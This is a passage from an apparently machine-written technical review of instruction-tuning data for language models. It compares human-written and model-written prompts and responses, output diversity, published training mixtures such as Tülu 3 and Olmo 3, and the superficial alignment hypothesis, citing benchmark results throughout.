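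That last result fits poorly with the argument that consistency helps. A dataset in which one answer in twenty follows a new format is hardly more uniform than before, and may be less uniform. If most of the gain still appears, a few examples of a good format may matter more than making every example look alike. But the full improvement was only about 0.3 on a composite ten-point scale, so two-thirds of it could easily be noise. People also declared more ties than GPT-4 did when comparing the readability of answers, and the researchers suspect that GPT-4 gave too much weight to surface format.

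### Responses that the base model finds likely

Model-written answers are more predictable and more uniform than human ones. For the 407 LIMA prompts in the SCAR experiment, average perplexity was 4.42 for human answers and 2.51 for answers GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch, and the standard deviation fell from 1.53 to 0.64. The benefit of training on model-written answers could therefore come from lower perplexity rather than more consistent perplexity.

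Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, argue for training on responses with low surprisal, meaning those the base model is likely to produce. They reason that training on text far from what the model would produce can distort the knowledge and abilities it gained in pretraining. Their method, GRAPE, collects several responses to each prompt and keeps the one the base model gives the highest probability, so two base models can get different training sets for the same prompts.

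They tested this on about 80,000 reasoning prompts, using answers from six models, filtered for validity. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.5% on programming and mathematics tests when trained on the answers GRAPE chose, 38.8% when trained on answers from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest of the six models, and 31.7% when trained on a set of randomly chosen answers three times as large. For Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding scores were 56.7%, 42.9% and 39.4%. One of the six models was a larger Qwen, so GRAPE probably had plenty of answers to choose from in a style familiar to Qwen2.5-7B.

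These results count against the simplest argument from consistency, because GRAPE could mix answers from six writers and still beat a set by one excellent writer. They are weaker evidence about linguistic form, since all the answers followed the same step-by-step layout. GRAPE also did well on more varied data. When it selected from about a million existing responses to 350,400 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B trained on its selections scored 35.9 on average, compared with 32.8 for random selections and 34.2 for all the responses. Training on the least likely responses gave 30.8 (the published results label them "Highest", apparently meaning highest perplexity).

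The two explanations overlap a good deal. Harada and colleagues' finding that predictable datasets helped more supports GRAPE, but a consistent chatbot style may be part of what makes text predictable. Li and colleagues compared SCAR with selection by low perplexity. On the mixed GPT-3.5 data, a model trained on the most predictable tenth scored 4.54%, well below SCAR's 6.61%. This is not quite a test of GRAPE, because picking the most predictable examples from a whole dataset also favours prompts with easy answers, whereas GRAPE keeps the prompts fixed.

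The fit between training answers and the model being trained still seems to matter for recent reasoning models. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B got worse when trained on answers written entirely by DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS, two stronger models. The researchers then had Qwen3-8B write parts of each answer itself. Training on these joint answers beat training on the stronger model's own answers by 3.45% with DeepSeek-R1 and 16.79% with GPT-OSS.

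The value of an answer as training data depends on more than its likelihood under the model. Zhang and colleagues trained base models on something close to their own answers, generated by an already tuned copy of the same model. Llama-3.1-8B's average fell to 29.4%, compared with 36.8% for the original dataset. They attribute the decline to less diverse solutions, though mistakes in the copy's answers may have contributed.

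### Loss of variety

The main objection to uniform training text is that it can narrow what a model writes. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, had twelve models answer Dolly's prompts and compared their answers with the employees'. The models' answers were about three times as long but overlapped more in wording, and their vocabulary grew more slowly as the amount of text increased. Differences in meaning were slight.

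Schaffelder and Gatt then fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B on different sets of answers. They measured the perplexity of each tuned model's output, meaning how hard it was to predict using the original model. The original model's own output had an average perplexity of 1.30. Training on answers from a single model (the same Llama) lowered this to 1.26, while answers from four models raised it to 1.38 and human answers raised it to 2.68. Using several models therefore prevented the narrowing but provided very little of the range that human text did. High perplexity is not always desirable, since nonsense has it too.

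Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of diversity through the training of Olmo 3, an open model with published data. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt and measured how much these differed in meaning. After instruction tuning on 2.3 million examples written by two models, diversity was 62% below that of the base model. Olmo's developers then trained this model on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, which reduced the gap to 38%. Later training on preferences and rewards reversed this gain, and the finished model's diversity was 66% below the base model's. For a finished version trained without the wider data, the gap was slightly smaller, at 62%.

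Part of such a loss of variety is welcome, because a model's responses vary less when it makes fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct responses only. On a programming test, 38% of the drop remained, so most of it came from removing errors. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained. The trade-off between variety and quality was sharpest in fiction. The base model's 16 stories amounted to about seven distinct ones, and the fully trained models' stories to fewer than three, but a judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time.

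More varied training data may not fully prevent repetitive responses. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that a base model already favours certain answers, and that instruction tuning reveals and strengthens these preferences. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 950 examples from LIMA, plus 30 metaphors that showed the format, and asked it for metaphors about five other topics. For four of the five, it clearly preferred one image that appeared in none of the metaphors in its training data. When they added a single example comparing time to a sandwich, the model ignored it and still compared time to a river in 48 of 100 attempts. By contrast, adding a single example of an image it already preferred raised that image's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic.

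Fortier and colleagues conclude that tuning can amplify such habits but not introduce them. Their results qualify this slightly, since the model did learn the sandwich after five to seven copies. Developers who want unusual answers apparently have to include them repeatedly, while a uniform dataset can easily reinforce the usual ones.

Prompts can vary while the answers stay in one style, and the prompts may matter more for ability. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) describes sets of model-written mathematics problems based on 0.1% to 10% of the problems in GSM8K. The measured diversity of these sets correlated with the performance of the models trained on them. Li and colleagues likewise consider variety in prompts more important than variety in responses, and recommend removing duplicate prompts before using SCAR, which may otherwise select the same prompt several times.

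Training on human text can restore variety, but it has drawbacks. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports that fine-tuning made model-written mathematics problems and essay feedback less alike, lowering their average similarity in meaning by 20.6%. Only 75% of the tuned models' feedback comments met the researchers' criteria for accuracy or relevance. The models also overused questions, which appeared in 41.5% of their comments, compared with 27% of the teachers' comments they were trained on.

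## Dividing the work between experts, users and models

If prompts need variety and responses need a consistent style, a developer can get them from different sources. Chatbot users can supply the prompts, because they ask for things they actually want. A capable model can write most of the responses. Experts are expensive, so they should write and check only the examples that a model is likely to get wrong.

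Developers of open models already divide the work between users and models in roughly this way, and several experiments have tested that part of the argument. Experts play a very small role in the published recipes, so there is little evidence about what they add.

### Real requests with new answers

Two large collections of chatbot conversations supply most of the requests from real users. WildChat contains about a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million with 25 different models. The prompts stay useful for years, but the quality of the replies is limited to what those chatbots could produce at the time.

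Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, therefore kept users' prompts from LMSYS conversations but replaced the replies. They took the first user message from each conversation and removed toxic conversations and duplicates, which left 453,889 prompts. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-IT, two models with downloadable weights, then each answered every prompt.

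The competing data came from Magpie, a family of datasets in which a model writes both the prompts and the responses. Magpie's developers gave a chat model only the template text that normally comes before a user's message. The model generated a likely user message, which became the prompt, and then answered it.

In each of two comparisons, the datasets were the same size and the same model wrote the responses in both, so the prompts were the main remaining difference that could affect the results. The table gives the scores of Llama-3.1-8B after training on each dataset. GPT-4 graded the model's answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn conversations.

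| Model that wrote the responses | Examples | Magpie (model-written prompts) | Human-written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma-2-27B-IT | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

Models trained on human prompts scored higher both times, by about 0.6 and 0.7 points. The comparisons were closely but not perfectly matched. To equalise the sizes, Ma and colleagues kept the human-prompt examples whose responses a model rated highest, about one in nine in the first comparison. This selection could have raised the scores, although training on all 453,055 Llama responses gave a still higher score of 6.82. A third comparison, at 300,000 examples, had a smaller gap (6.54 against 6.40), but it does not isolate the effect of the prompts, because a 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote Magpie's responses and the 405-billion-parameter one wrote the others.

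Replacing the old replies made a much bigger difference than using human prompts. Training on the original LMSYS replies gave a score of only 4.15, even when a model picked the best reply for each repeated prompt. Using Llama responses instead raised the score by 2.67 points. These responses were newer and came from one model instead of 25, so better content and a more uniform style may both have contributed.

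Human prompts did not lead to higher scores on every base model. OLMo-2-13B scored 6.85 after training on a multi-turn version of Magpie and 6.49 after training on human prompts with Llama's responses. The model trained on human prompts scored higher on the first question in each conversation (7.50 against 7.16) but much lower on the follow-up (5.39 against 6.50). Ma and colleagues had kept only opening messages, so their data contained no follow-ups.

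They also machine-translated the prompts into Japanese and had the same two models answer them. Four of the five base models tuned on Gemma's responses scored higher on a Japanese version of MT-Bench than their officially released chat versions. However, the tuned models remained weak on subjects such as Japanese history and social manners unless developers had first continued pretraining them on Japanese text. Translated English prompts also rarely cover such subjects, a gap that Aya's volunteers set out to fill.

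A later comparison is less favourable to human prompts. In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained two base models on several public datasets and tested them on WildBench, which has 1,024 requests from real conversations. GPT-4o graded the answers.

| Training data | Prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
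| WildChat, original replies | Users | 21.69 | 29.99 |
| LMSYS, Llama-3.1-405B's responses | Users | 30.94 | 42.05 |
| LMSYS, Gemma-2-27B's responses | Users | 36.20 | 46.84 |
| Magpie-Pro | Llama-3-70B | 26.85 | 42.91 |
| WebR-Pro | Model, from web text | 37.19 | 54.40 |

Magpie slightly outscored one of the human-prompt sets on Qwen3. WebR-Pro, in which a model turns web pages into prompts and responses, beat both human-prompt sets on both base models using a fifth as many examples. Different models wrote the responses in each dataset, so these results don't contradict the matched comparison, but they show that a good response writer can outweigh the advantage of real requests. WildChat with its original replies came last by a wide margin.

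Ichinose and colleagues then held the prompts and the response writer fixed and changed only how the writer chose its words. Their method compares a chat model with the base model it came from, and scores each possible next token $v$ by

$$s(v) = \log P_{\text{chat}}(v) - \log P_{\text{base}}(v)$$

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the response so far. A token to which the chat model gives a probability of 0.4 and the base model 0.1 scores 1.39, while a token at 0.5 under both scores zero. The method picks the highest-scoring token, after excluding any that the chat model itself considers too unlikely. The resulting text exaggerates whatever the chat model learned after pretraining.

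Training on contrastive responses that Gemma-3-27B wrote to 250,333 LMSYS prompts raised Llama-3.1-8B's WildBench score from 48.30 to 54.12. Training on the best of five ordinary responses gave only 48.97. A judge model rated the contrastive responses no better than ordinary ones, so grading the responses this way would not have shown a developer which dataset was more useful for training.

### Lucie-7B's two versions

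Developers who don't want to depend on another company's chatbot may prefer responses that people wrote. Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset*, released two tuned versions of the same French and English base model. They trained Lucie-7B-Instruct-human-data on 214,512 examples that people produced, and Lucie-7B-Instruct-v1.1 on about 1.38 million examples, most of them written by models.

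The two mixtures share 105,916 examples, mainly pairs of translated sentences and research tasks converted into prompts with templates. The human-data version adds 108,596 examples from Dolly, OpenAssistant and Aya, many of them machine translations of what Databricks employees wrote in English. The other version replaces these with 1,278,504 examples containing text from ChatGPT and other models, including nearly 200,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions.

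The clearest difference was in mathematics, where the v1.1 model scored nearly 20 points higher than the human-data model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. The two models were roughly equal on French and other multilingual tests, although only about 6% of v1.1's examples were in French.

Gouvert and colleagues changed the amount of data, its subject and its authorship at the same time, so their comparison cannot show that ChatGPT's writing is better training data than people's. Their other attempts suggest that model-written text was not enough on its own. Of the many mixtures they tried with synthetic data, v1.1 scored more than twice as high on GSM8K as the next best. The base model scored 23.5% before tuning, which puts v1.1 at a little over 40% and the runner-up at about the human-data model's level or below. The choice of mathematics examples therefore probably mattered more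 than including model-written text.

The v1.1 model also became worse at using long documents. Researchers test this by hiding a sentence in a long text and asking the model to retrieve it. The human-data model, like the base model, could do so in texts of up to 32,000 tokens, but v1.1 managed only 22,000. Gouvert and colleagues suspect that the cause was longer training on sequences cut at 4,096 tokens. An earlier Lucie model's result supports them, because that model was tuned on about a quarter as much synthetic data as v1.1 and could still retrieve sentences from texts of 32,000 tokens.

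### The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 recipes

Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, has published two of the most detailed accounts of a full training mixture. *Tulu 3* covers models built on Meta's Llama 3.1, and *Olmo 3* (2025) covers models that Ai2 trained from scratch. Olmo 3 has an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out its reasoning first. The table divides these models' instruction-tuning prompts by source, using the published counts for each dataset. The Think counts are for the 7-billion-parameter model.

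| Source of prompts | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 Instruct | Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users (WildChat) | 10.6% | 14.1% | 3.7% |
| Volunteers (OpenAssistant, Aya) | 11.4% | 5.0% | 4.6% |
| Skilled annotators (No Robots) | 1.0% | – | – |
| Converted research datasets | 11.2% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Sets for particular skills, such as mathematics, programming and safety | 65.8% | 76.3% | 91.5% |
| Total prompts | 939,344 | 2,152,112 | 2,268,468 |

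Models write many of the prompts for particular skills. To keep GPT-4o from repeating the same few problems, Tülu 3's developers gave it one of about 250,000 short descriptions of a person each time, such as a machine-learning researcher, and asked for a problem that suited that person. These persona-based sets make up 30% of the mixture.

Tülu 3's developers generally kept existing responses if a person or a leading model had written them. GPT-4o answered the remaining prompts, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the programs for the persona-based coding problems. Volunteers, annotators or the developers wrote the responses in about an eighth of Tülu 3's examples, not counting the converted research datasets. The developers left out ShareGPT because its users had never agreed to let anyone train on their conversations, and used WildChat instead.

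People wrote almost none of the answers in Olmo 3 Think's training data. Its developers kept the prompts from OpenAssistant and Aya but used DeepSeek-R1 to write new responses with reasoning. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote most of the mathematics and programming answers. The sharp loss of variety that Karouzos and colleagues measured followed training on examples from these two models. For programming, QwQ-32B produced up to 16 solutions to each problem, and software kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. In this recipe, automatic checks do much of the work that proponents of dividing labour would assign to experts.

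### Removing and adding sources

Tülu 3's developers retrained the 8-billion-parameter model several times, leaving out one group of data each time. In the table, AlpacaEval is the model's win rate, as scored by a judge and adjusted for response length. IFEval measures how often a model obeys instructions that software can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The average covers twelve tests.

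| Data removed | Average | AlpacaEval | IFEval | MATH | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 12.4 | 72.8 | 31.5 | 93.1 |
| WildChat | 58.9 | 7.5 | 70.1 | 31.8 | 95.2 |
| Persona-based sets | 58.6 | 13.5 | 53.6 | 30.1 | 93.9 |
| Mathematics | 58.2 | 12.0 | 70.6 | 23.5 | 93.5 |
| Safety | 58.0 | 12.4 | 71.0 | 32.6 | 74.7 |

Each group mostly helped with its own kind of task. Removing real users' conversations hurt open-ended chat most, while removing the persona-based sets hurt precise instruction following. The drops in the average score are small but unlikely to be due to chance, since five training runs that differed only in random seed had average scores between 59.8 and 60.1.

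The 19-point drop on IFEval overstates how much persona-based data helps instruction following in general, because the developers built the relevant prompts around the same 25 types of constraint that IFEval uses. They also write that removing the persona-based sets lowered the GSM8K score, but the score rose slightly, from 76.2 to 76.8. The WildChat result does not separate the effect of users' prompts from that of GPT-4's replies, because the developers removed both together.

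For *Olmo 3*, the developers tested data sources by adding up to 100,000 examples at a time to a base mixture of 100,000. In tests for the Instruct version, adding WildChat raised the AlpacaEval score from 5.8 to 19.2 and gave the highest average of the eight additions, 30.9, compared with 29.0 for the base mixture. Adding Aya barely changed the average (29.1), but these tests are in English, so they could not measure what speakers of other languages had contributed.

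Think's base mixture consisted of reasoning problems. Adding WildChat and OpenAssistant prompts, with responses from DeepSeek-R1, raised the average from 39.2 to 44.2. Persona-based prompts for instruction following raised it to 45.9, and a set of verified model-written solutions called SYNTHETIC-2 raised it to 47.3. Each addition also enlarged the training set, to as much as double its size, so some of each gain may come from additional training.

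Requests from real users need a lot of cleaning. Olmo 3's developers removed or reduced WildChat prompts that were irrelevant to their model, such as requests for images and the many greetings, and thought this improved its behaviour. They also limited WildChat to 35% of the prompts in their preference data, and a footnote suggests they did so because they disliked the prompts they had read.

Both recipes also use models to produce the preference data. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated four responses to each prompt, mostly from different models. Adding new prompts improved the results, but increasing the number of pairs from 64,000 to 383,000 by reusing the same prompts did not, which supports the view that new prompts are the scarce resource. The developers of Olmo 3 Think skipped the rating and treated a response from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 as better than one from its 0.6-billion-parameter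 version. Further instruction tuning on the larger model's responses made Olmo 3 worse, but training it to prefer those responses over the smaller model's improved it.

Neither recipe necessarily makes the best use of its data. For *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) had more than 50 open models answer WildChat's prompts. They report that a mixture based on these answers outperformed Tülu 3's instruction-tuning mixture while using 40% as many examples.

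### Prompts without users

Developers may not need users either if a model can write good requests. In *HSS-Synth*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in the humanities and social sciences, where few questions have answers that software can check. They selected web documents and had a model write a detailed request that each document could satisfy, then answer it with access to the document. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the resulting dataset and on 14 others, each limited to about 230,000 examples, and averaged the scores over eight abilities.

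Tuning on WildChat, the only dataset that Peng and colleagues class as "human-crafted" in their comparison, gave an average score of 51.66. Magpie gave 54.59, WebR-Pro 55.49 and HSS-Synth 57.84. The untuned model's eight published scores average 47.9, although Peng and colleagues list its average as 50.73, which would mean that WildChat barely improved it.

WildChat is labelled as human data, but people wrote only its prompts, and ChatGPT wrote the replies. Ma and colleagues had already found that old chatbot replies were much worse training data than new ones, and the HSS-Synth comparison did not include a version of WildChat with newer replies. The comparison therefore shows that recent synthetic datasets can outperform an old chat log, but it is little evidence about whether people or models write better prompts.

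HSS-Synth also led mainly in the abilities it was built for. It scored 60.01 for writing, against 42.59 for Magpie and 32.37 for WildChat, while the three were within a point of one another on world knowledge. Length may account for part of the lead in writing, since other models graded the writing and HSS-Synth's responses averaged 1,635 tokens, almost four times as long as those in the other two datasets.

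Other developers have gone further. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from December 2026, describes a 4-billion-parameter research agent trained entirely in simulated search environments on software-generated tasks. *It's All Training* (2026) reports also replacing the web text used in pretraining with synthetic text. The researchers trained three otherwise identical 600-million-parameter models, one on a synthetic corpus that already included instructions and answers, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. They then tuned the Wikipedia and PDF models on about 140,000 further examples. The synthetic model still led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice questions and 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. Even after tuning, the other two did no better than guessing on MMLU, the knowledge test, so they were weak baselines, and the result may not carry over to larger models.

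### What experts contribute

The claim that experts should handle the hard examples has the least evidence. Tülu 3's developers did not test their model without No Robots, the small part of its training data written by skilled annotators. No Robots is missing from Olmo 3's list of sources, but this does not show that it was unhelpful, because Ai2 probably removed it when filtering out data with non-commercial licences.

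Companies also pay specialists, such as doctors and programmers, to write difficult prompts, answers and grading criteria. They seldom release this material, just as Meta did not release its Llama 2 examples, so outsiders cannot retrain a model with the material left out.

Experts can also write a standard and leave a model to apply it, which costs far less than having them write or check every example. For HSS-Synth, experts wrote twelve criteria for judging web documents, covering basic quality, such as grammar and accuracy, as well as depth of knowledge, emotion and literary variety. Qwen3-30B-A3B graded the documents, and Peng and colleagues kept those that earned full marks for readability and met set minimums on the other criteria.

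Peng and colleagues had 20 raters from outside the project check the grading on more than 400 texts. The model's label matched the majority of the raters 86% of the time. This is good evidence that the model could apply the criteria much as people would, but it doesn't show that the criteria improve the trained model. They also tried two simpler methods with the same source documents and writing model, one that rephrases each document and one that writes a basic request for it. The resulting models averaged 42.50 and 37.57, both below the untuned model. Their own method reached 51.26 with more detailed requests, 55.22 once they discarded requests that didn't match their documents, and 57.84 when the model could consult the document as it answered. Documents that met the experts' standard were not enough without these later steps, all of which models carried out.

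## Whether instruction tuning teaches only style

If instruction tuning only selects a base model's manner of answering, a thousand uniform examples should be enough, and it matters little who writes them. If it also adds ability, developers need many correct examples that cover the right subjects.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues took the first view when they introduced LIMA, proposing that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Later training, which they call alignment, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A subdistribution is one part of the range of text the model can already produce. A base model was trained on explanations of yeast in textbooks, recipes and forum arguments, so it could answer the question about bread dough in any of those styles. Tuning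 makes it answer in the style of an assistant.

Zhou and colleagues themselves predicted from this idea that a rather small set of examples should be enough. Other predictions also follow from it. A tuned model should mostly choose the same words as its base model, except where the choice affects tone or layout. Showing the base model a few examples in its prompt should work nearly as well as training it. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning should depend on the base model and stop rising once the tuned model has learned the format. LIMA's results provide little evidence about these further predictions, because they are based on which answers people preferred.

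### Copies of ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether training a weaker model on ChatGPT's answers could give it ChatGPT's abilities. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two LLaMA models (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers, mostly from ShareGPT. About 70 crowd workers then compared the fine-tuned models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which were which. They rated roughly 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, a figure that, like LIMA's, combines wins and ties.

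On tests with known answers, however, models trained on broad conversations did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. These tests were MMLU's knowledge questions, programming problems and Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. The table gives the scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
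| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT examples imitating the test | 22 | 27 |

For the last row, the researchers gave ChatGPT ten questions from the test's validation set and had it write thousands of similar ones, with answers a few words long. Training on these examples closed about a third of the gap between the 7-billion-parameter model and ChatGPT, and nearly two-thirds of the gap for the larger model.

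The score could fall from 17 to 10 even if the model forgot no facts, because the test gives credit only for an exact match with a reference answer. A model that has learned to reply in paragraphs can lose marks for things it knows, and a model trained on brief answers can gain marks without knowing more. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect that conversational training conflicts with the benchmarks, and the table doesn't distinguish the effect of that conflict from a change in knowledge. However, scores rose steadily with larger base models but not with more conversations, as the hypothesis predicts.

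The copies learned ChatGPT's style thoroughly. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA model also used a list 13% of the time, and the copy trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT itself was also a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 98% of the copy's answers and 57% of the base model's. One copy compared two reinforcement learning methods in a neat list with an introduction and a summary, but the content was wrong throughout.

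The crowd workers missed such errors despite several precautions. The researchers left out programming prompts because they thought workers could not review them reliably, and they took the majority of three ratings for each prompt. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends. Preference results like these are therefore weak evidence of accuracy.

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They add that imitating a more capable model may do harm, because training a model to state facts it hasn't learned teaches it to guess. If they are right, expert-written answers carry the same risk when they contain facts the base model hasn't learned.

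### Which words change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the prediction about word choice. They had a tuned model write an answer. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the two models' first choices agreed at 77.7% of positions across 1,000 prompts, and the tuned model's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. The tokens that differed most were largely stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. The differences were greatest near the start of an answer.

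This is good evidence that the base model could already supply most of the content. But the percentages overstate how alike the models are, since the base model always continued from text that the tuned model had chosen. If an answer starts "Dough rises because", the base model may well continue with "yeast", but given only the question, it might have produced more questions about baking. A single token, such as a multiplication sign where a division sign belongs, can also make an answer wrong, and 7.8% of a 200-token solution to a mathematics problem is about 16 tokens.

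Lin and colleagues then tried to produce an assistant without any training. Their method, URIAL, puts a fixed 1,011-token text before the user's question. The text contains general instructions and three example answers in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where one fits, and a short summary. Language models graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including factuality, engagement and safety. The table gives the averages.

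| Base model | Simple template | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the two stronger base models, three examples in the prompt did slightly better than the developers' own tuning. A different set of three gave Mistral-7B almost the same score (4.64), so the result didn't depend on one particular set. Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18 with plainly written examples and no general instructions.

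The average score counts engagement as heavily as factuality, which favours URIAL because it is built around engaging examples. However, the judge also rated Mistral-7B's answers as more factual with URIAL than after tuning, by 4.50 to 4.29. In one case the tuned model answered incorrectly that Facebook's parent company had not changed its name, while the base model with URIAL gave the correct answer. Lin and colleagues say that tuning may still be necessary for programming, mathematics and agents.

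Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, found that whether instruction tuning teaches only style also depends on the training method. They compared full fine-tuning, which can change all of a model's weights, with LoRA, which leaves them fixed and trains a small set of added weights. LoRA changed mainly the first few words of each sentence, and increasing the training set from 1,000 examples to 52,000 or even 326,000 barely affected the quality of the answers. Full fine-tuning changed words throughout the answers but did not improve them. Models trained with LoRA on 1,000 examples gave more factual and useful answers than fully fine-tuned models trained on much larger sets. This was true even for medical questions when the larger set was medical.

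Ghosh and colleagues attribute many of the fully tuned models' errors to words borrowed from similar training examples, partly because about 81% of the words at strongly changed positions also occur in the training data. That figure is weak evidence without a comparison, because a dataset of 52,000 examples contains most common words. Their training settings may also have exaggerated the damage, since they used the same learning rate for both methods, five times LIMA's initial rate. Meta's own chat version of Llama-2-7B outperformed all of their models of that size, which suggests that better data or training on preferences can add something their datasets did not.

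### Reasoning errors keep falling

Conversation is where style counts most. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* turns to tasks with checkable answers, including grade-school mathematics, programming and factual questions that take several steps. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Scale AI trained Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on growing numbers of examples, up to 10,000. Accuracy roughly followed a power law,

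$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is accuracy, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. Under this law, doubling the accuracy takes $2^b$ times as many examples. If $b$ were 3, a model that solved 20% of problems after 500 examples would need 4,000 to solve 40%. The law must fail at some point, because accuracy cannot pass 100%, but it fitted the range the researchers tested.

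To find out what was improving, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers of Llama-3 models by type of error. Format errors had nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full training set, which had 7,500 examples for mathematics. They also found that total errors correlated more closely with reasoning errors than with format errors. This correlation adds little, since it rests on four versions of each model, but the continuing fall in reasoning errors is hard to explain as a matter of style.

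They also trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of GSM8K's test problems, and the GSM8K model solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, using the instructions from LIMA's own evaluation, it chose the LIMA model's answer 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K model's 0.24% of the time. On multi-step factual questions, however, where the LIMA model was again less accurate, GPT-4o chose the other model's answer 57% of the time and the LIMA model's 20% of the time.

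These results count against the claim that a small, stylish dataset is enough for every purpose. They count less clearly against Zhou and colleagues' claim that models learn their knowledge "almost entirely" in pretraining. The researchers restate this as "entirely", which is easier to refute. More examples could also improve accuracy by making a model use its existing skills more reliably.

### A thousand worked solutions

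Two groups reported that even competition mathematics needs few training examples. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 problems with long, self-checking solutions, chosen from a pool of tens of millions of problems. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. Training the same model on 114,000 less selectively chosen examples raised its score to only 50.2%, and training it on 100,000 examples from another collection lowered its score from 16.5% to 6.5%.

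Ye and colleagues argue that a model needs both mathematical knowledge from pretraining and examples that show how to use it at length. To test the first part, they trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size, on the same 817 examples, and it reached only 10.0%. Because the two models differ mainly in pretraining, this supports the view that the examples drew on what the newer model had already learned. Solution quality also mattered, as training on the best-organised and most thoroughly checked solutions gave scores about 15 points higher than training on the barest solutions to the same problems.

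*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) got a similar result by training on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. The same Qwen2.5 model rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on the AIME, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it reason longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Only 53.6% of the training solutions were correct, but the researchers kept the wrong ones to teach the process of reasoning. They attribute the gain to the activation of an ability from pretraining, an explanation close to LIMA's.

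Training on their full pool of about 59,000 questions gave 53.3%, and training on 1,000 random questions gave 36.7%. The test has only 30 problems, worth 3.3 points each, so the full pool could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points worse than the selected thousand to 20 points better. The baseline is also uncertain, because the two groups' scores for the same untuned model differ by ten points.

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was already instruction-tuned, so neither study shows what 1,000 examples would do for a base model. Training on 1,000 examples also did not match the best result available. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that a model trained on 800,000 reasoning examples scored 72.6% on the same exam, and that it was an open question whether 1,000 could match it.

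Larger experiments have since found gains from more data. Li, Emad and colleagues (2025), in *NaturalThoughts*, had DeepSeek-R1 answer questions from many fields and trained two smaller models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on between 1,000 and 500,000 of the answers. Scores on general science and reasoning tests rose steadily as the training set grew, even when the researchers chose examples at random. Selection still mattered, because difficult questions that called for varied strategies helped more per example. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports continuing gains in mathematics, programming and science well beyond 31,600 examples. The models trained in these experiments were much smaller than the 32-billion-parameter model in LIMO and s1, and may have had less existing ability to draw on. The larger sets also meant far more training, because the models went through them several times.

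### The length of the shortest program

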